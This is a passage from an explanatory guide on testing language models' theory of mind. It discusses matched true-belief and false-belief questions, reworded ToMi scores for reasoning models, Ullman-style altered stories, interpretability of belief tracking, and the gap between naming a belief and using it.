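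In version 2, a *matched true-belief question*, Carla is right about Ben, and Ben is right about the room. A respondent that always names the old room gets this version wrong, but would get full marks on a test made up only of conversations like version 1. The last two respondents give different answers to version 3.

A similar pair of conversations can expose a model that always answers "does not know". The model is right if Kailey goes for coffee while Linda describes her dog, but wrong if Kailey stays. It scores 100% on the first kind of conversation and 0% on the second. Its average is 50%, the same as tossing a coin, so the tester should report the two scores separately.

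Most models won't follow a habit every time. If a model names the old room out of habit on a share *h* of the questions and tracks beliefs correctly on the rest, it scores 100% on false-belief questions and 1 − *h* on true-belief ones. A true-belief score of 80% would then mean that the model answered a fifth of the questions out of habit.

The wording can also let a model answer correctly by copying. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes second-order questions about colours. A small model answered 94% correctly when the text mentioned only one colour, but 28% when it mentioned two. Guessing between the two colours would have scored about 50%, and the model did much worse because it tended to give the true colour. The test also varied which colour came last, to catch models that repeat the most recent one.

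### Recall questions

A factual recall question checks whether the model has followed the story. ToMi, the test with program-written stories about moved objects, includes questions about where the object is now and where it was at the beginning. A model that hasn't followed the story will get these wrong along with the belief questions, but one that uses a shortcut to answer the belief questions will usually get them right.

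These questions leave out who saw the move, the fact that matters most for a belief. A model could correctly answer that the rehearsal was in the library and is now in the gym without tracking that Ben was listening. A better set would also include "Could Ben hear Carla when she mentioned the gym?" and "Did Carla know he could?" If a model answers both correctly but gets Carla's belief wrong, the error is in its reasoning about beliefs rather than its reading of the conversation.

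### The trade-off on reworded ToMi

Sclar and colleagues used GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, to reword ToMi's sentences, then filtered the results by hand. The reworded sentences are more varied and describe actions less directly. In 2025, Kim and colleagues tested reasoning models on 600 of the reworded questions. These are some of the models' scores on the belief questions.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
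|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 68% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37% | 67.8% |
| o1, medium effort | 96% | 45.5% | 70.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97% | 49% | 73% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| QwQ 32B preview | 27.5% | 90% | 58.8% |

o1 scored 96–100% on the false-belief questions but 36–49% on the true-belief ones, which should be easier because the character knows where the object is. ToMi questions have two possible answers, the original and the final location, so a model that was guessing would score about 50% on both kinds. o1's scores look more like a bias toward the original location. QwQ, an open reasoning model, shows the opposite bias.

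The other explanation is that some true-belief questions have wrong answer keys. The original ToMi gives good reason to suspect this, because You et al. found that about a third of its second-order "no-ToM" keys contradicted the story. In the errors that Arodi and Cheung printed, the key gave the object's real location even though the person had not seen the object move. A model that tracked beliefs correctly would choose the original location and lose the mark, as o1 did.

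Those errors can't explain the whole drop. In the paper that introduced the reworded version, Sclar and colleagues corrected mislabelled second-order questions. Even if they had corrected none of them, and every true-belief question were second-order, a perfect respondent would still score about 68%, and including first-order questions would raise that score.

The results for o3-mini are even harder to attribute to errors in the answer keys. Raising its reasoning effort lowered its true-belief score from 65.5% to 28.5% on the same questions with the same keys. If o3-mini had become better at tracking beliefs and its score fell only because of bad keys, most of the keys would have to be wrong. With more effort, o1's true-belief score rose instead, from 37% to 49%.

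The new wording may also sometimes obscure who was in the room. That could explain why no model or method averaged more than 77% on the belief questions, even though models answered the factual questions almost perfectly. Kim and colleagues had people check BigToM's questions but describe no such check for reworded ToMi. High scores from models like QwQ don't show that the answer keys are correct either, because a model that always names the real location would also match a wrong key.

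All the reasoning models wrote more before their wrong answers to belief questions than before their right ones, so the preference did not come from answering quickly. They may have reasoned their way to a false belief, or had trouble with unclear text.

A preference for false beliefs is more likely to be the main cause, though faulty questions may add to it. Reading the true-belief questions that o1 missed could settle the matter. The scores move in half-points, which suggests 200 questions of each kind, so there are only about 100 to 130 to read for each version of o1. Another check would be to test o1 on the version of ToMi in *Think Twice* (2023), the paper behind SimToM. That version has corrected answer keys but keeps the original plain wording. If o1's true-belief score recovered there, the rewording would be the most likely main cause.

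Models may not show the same preference in conversations. *DIAMONDs* (2025) tests models on discussions in which some participants miss updates to numerical information. Claude 3.5 answered 78.4% of the true-belief questions correctly but only 28.1% of the false-belief ones, so it erred in the opposite direction from o1. A tester needs both kinds of question because they can't know in advance which kind a model will tend to get wrong.

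### Stories that make the usual answer wrong

The psychologist Tomer Ullman introduced altered belief tasks for language models in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), starting from two stories that GPT-3.5 had passed. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box.

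Ullman made four changes to each story. These are some of them, with the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to the wrong answer when completing a sentence about the person's belief.

| Change | Wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
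| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | John thinks it is in the basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks it is in the basket | 99% |

A respondent that relies on the familiar story passes the original version and fails the altered one. Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine got 100 simple multiplications right but failed at 213 × 261, we would suspect that it had memorised the answers rather than conclude that it was 99% of the way to multiplying.

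*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) turned Ullman's examples into a larger test. On stories about moved objects, GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the familiar false-belief versions. It scored 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object sat on top of them instead of inside. Shapira and colleagues suggest that models are biased toward surprising stories, since people rarely write that someone saw a thing and knew it was there.

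A model can also fail an altered story because it misses an ordinary inference. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) added a few words at a time to stories about transparent containers with misleading labels.

| Version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Transparent container | 20% |
| She also looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
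| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

The last version helped far more than the two similar control sentences, so extra length or a mention of her mind can't explain most of the gain. GPT-4 could use the stated fact that she recognised the contents, but it didn't infer this from her looking. But the added words come close to stating her belief, so the 90% is weaker evidence of belief tracking than an unaided success would be.

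All of these stories are first-order. A tester could change the correct answer to the second-order question about Carla by having Ben walk in and say, "The gym, then." Carla would then know that he knows, so "the library" would be wrong. Adding a joke would also be useful, because Gong and colleagues found that models sometimes treat a claim, question or joke as a fact that everyone now accepts. If Dev jokes that they could always sing on the roof, nobody should end up expecting to rehearse there.

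### Newer models on old and altered tasks

In January 2026, de Haan and colleagues reported results for GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini on classic and altered tasks. They tested Claude with and without extended reasoning. On second-order Sally-Anne stories, in which a character misses a change, every model got full marks except Grok-3-mini, which scored 0.67.

Each order had only three stories. A model that is right 37% of the time would pass all three about once in 20 attempts. The stories also test only false beliefs. If their answers follow the classic pattern, a model that always names the old location could pass them. The models first had to say what was actually true, which is a useful recall control, but there was no matched true-belief story.

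In the Imposing Memory test, respondents judge whether statements about longer stories are true or false. One statement was about whether Ama thought Matthias believed that Hannah liked him. The test comes from van Duijn, who counts the respondent as a level, so level 3 should correspond to second order here.

On questions about mental states, every model got full marks at level 2 and at the two hardest levels, 4 and 5. At level 3, only Claude with reasoning did. GPT-5 and Grok-3-mini scored 0.75 there, while DeepSeek R1 and Claude without reasoning scored 0.50. De Haan and colleagues note that the models made mistakes on the same questions, so those questions were probably difficult for some reason other than their order. The scores are consistent with as few as two questions per level. On the test's memory questions, no model scored below 0.75 at any level. The models made too few mistakes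 on either kind of question for a comparison to show much.

De Haan and colleagues mark more generously than these scores suggest. They give two points if both the answer and the reasoning are right, one if the reasoning comes close or the model corrects itself when asked why, and none if the reasoning is wrong. They then divide the average by two. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes "nike shoes" on the label himself. Claude without reasoning answered that Jake believed the box held Nike shoes. When asked "Why?", it replied that Jake had just put the toys there and would know better, and this correction earned one point.

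The follow-up shows whether the model can reach the right answer, but it also hints that the first answer was wrong. When a model showed its reasoning, the markers generally used that instead of a follow-up, so not every model got the same second chance. Across 14 questions on the altered tasks, Claude scored 71% with reasoning and 50% without it. Counting only full marks, the scores were 71% and 29%.

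De Haan and colleagues wrote new versions of Ullman's stories in case the models had seen the originals in training. The models did well on most of them but failed two almost completely:

- Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and leaves. Lin moves it to an aquarium, and Adu comes back. GPT-5 got half marks on both questions, and the other models got none.
- Adu puts a flower on top of a chest and leaves. Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase, and Adu comes back. Every model scored zero on both questions.

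The intended answer is the new location, because Adu can see the flower when he enters the room. In its reasoning for the second story, Claude called it "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. This is good evidence that a familiar pattern caused the error. De Haan and colleagues suggest instead that the task is hard to solve without picturing the room.

The story's wording may partly explain why models fail. Ullman's version of the second story includes the sentence "John looks around the room", but the new version omits it and ends by saying that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. A careful reader could answer "the chest" because Adu has only just come in. De Haan and colleagues report no human answers, so a tester should ask some people the same question, and also restore the missing sentence. If models then passed, their difficulty would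 be in inferring that Adu looks around rather than in working out what he believes after looking.

### What happens inside a model

Another way to look for a shortcut is to examine how a model produces its answer. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied two open models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B. They compared three kinds of outdated record:

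- Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and it moves after she drives away.
- A photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves.
- A Python program copies a list before the original changes.

Each had a matched version in which the record was up to date, such as one where Alice watches the truck move. Sahin and colleagues then copied the output of one *attention head* from one version to the other and measured how the answer shifted. An attention head is a component that carries information between parts of a text.

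They found two largely separate groups of heads. One group, in the middle layers, detects whether a record differs from the current state of the world. A later group retrieves the old or new location. Similar heads detected this mismatch for beliefs, photographs and code. Adding the mismatch signal from the photograph stories shifted the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than adding the signal from the belief stories did. The signal from code had about three-quarters of the effect.

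This is evidence that the model isn't just following a memorised Sally-Anne script, since a Python list has no characters who leave the room. It is also evidence against a fixed habit of naming the old location, because the mismatch heads distinguish the two versions. But it doesn't establish that the model has a separate way of reasoning about minds.

It also doesn't show how a model answers nested questions. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only first-order beliefs with a single update, not second-order beliefs or repeated updates. In the story where the rehearsal moves from the library to the gym and then to the hall, Carla thinks Ben believes it is in the gym, and she thinks Ben thinks Dev believes it is in the library. A mismatch signal alone wouldn't be enough to tell these beliefs apart, because both rooms differ from the hall. The model also needs to keep track of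 whose belief goes with which room.

### Knowing a belief and using it

A model may identify a person's belief correctly but fail to use it when predicting what the person will do. *SimpleToM* (2024) tests this with short stories in which someone is unaware of a key fact, such as a hidden defect in a grocery item. The questions are whether the person knows the fact, what they will do next, and whether that action was reasonable.

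In October 2026, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* reported that Llama 3.1 8B answered 99.4% of the first kind of question correctly, but only 28.9% of the second and 26.2% of the third. Guessing between the two options would give 50%. The model therefore tended to predict what someone who knew about the defect would do, even after answering correctly that the person didn't know. A reminder of the person's mental state raised its score on predicting actions to 63.2%.

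Wrong answer keys are an unlikely explanation here. SimpleToM kept only the 1,147 of 3,600 stories that all three annotators judged valid in every respect. The annotators also checked that the expected action made sense only if the person was unaware.

The 2026 study tested three fairly small models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, so the gap may be narrower in the strongest models. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) found a related gap in models answering without extended reasoning. These models made mistakes when choosing an action based on what a teammate knew, but they answered direct questions about the teammate's false belief in the same scenarios correctly 99.7% of the time.

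Direct questions also give models a hint. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) asked models to state the order of belief reasoning that questions in HI-TOM and FANToM required, and GPT-4o was almost always right. They argue that such tests therefore don't require models to notice that somebody's beliefs matter at all, which people have to do for themselves.

Neither SimpleToM nor the direct questions about a teammate's false belief measure this gap for second-order beliefs, and the October study had no matching pair of questions for HI-TOM. A tester could create one from the rehearsal conversation. The direct question is "Where does Carla think Ben believes the rehearsal is?" The practical question is "Carla decides to text everyone who she thinks still needs to hear about the gym. Whom does she text?" The answer is Ann and Ben, because Carla doesn't know that Ben overheard.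 A model that answers "the library" to the first question but leaves Ben out of the second has identified Carla's belief but hasn't used it to predict whom she texts.
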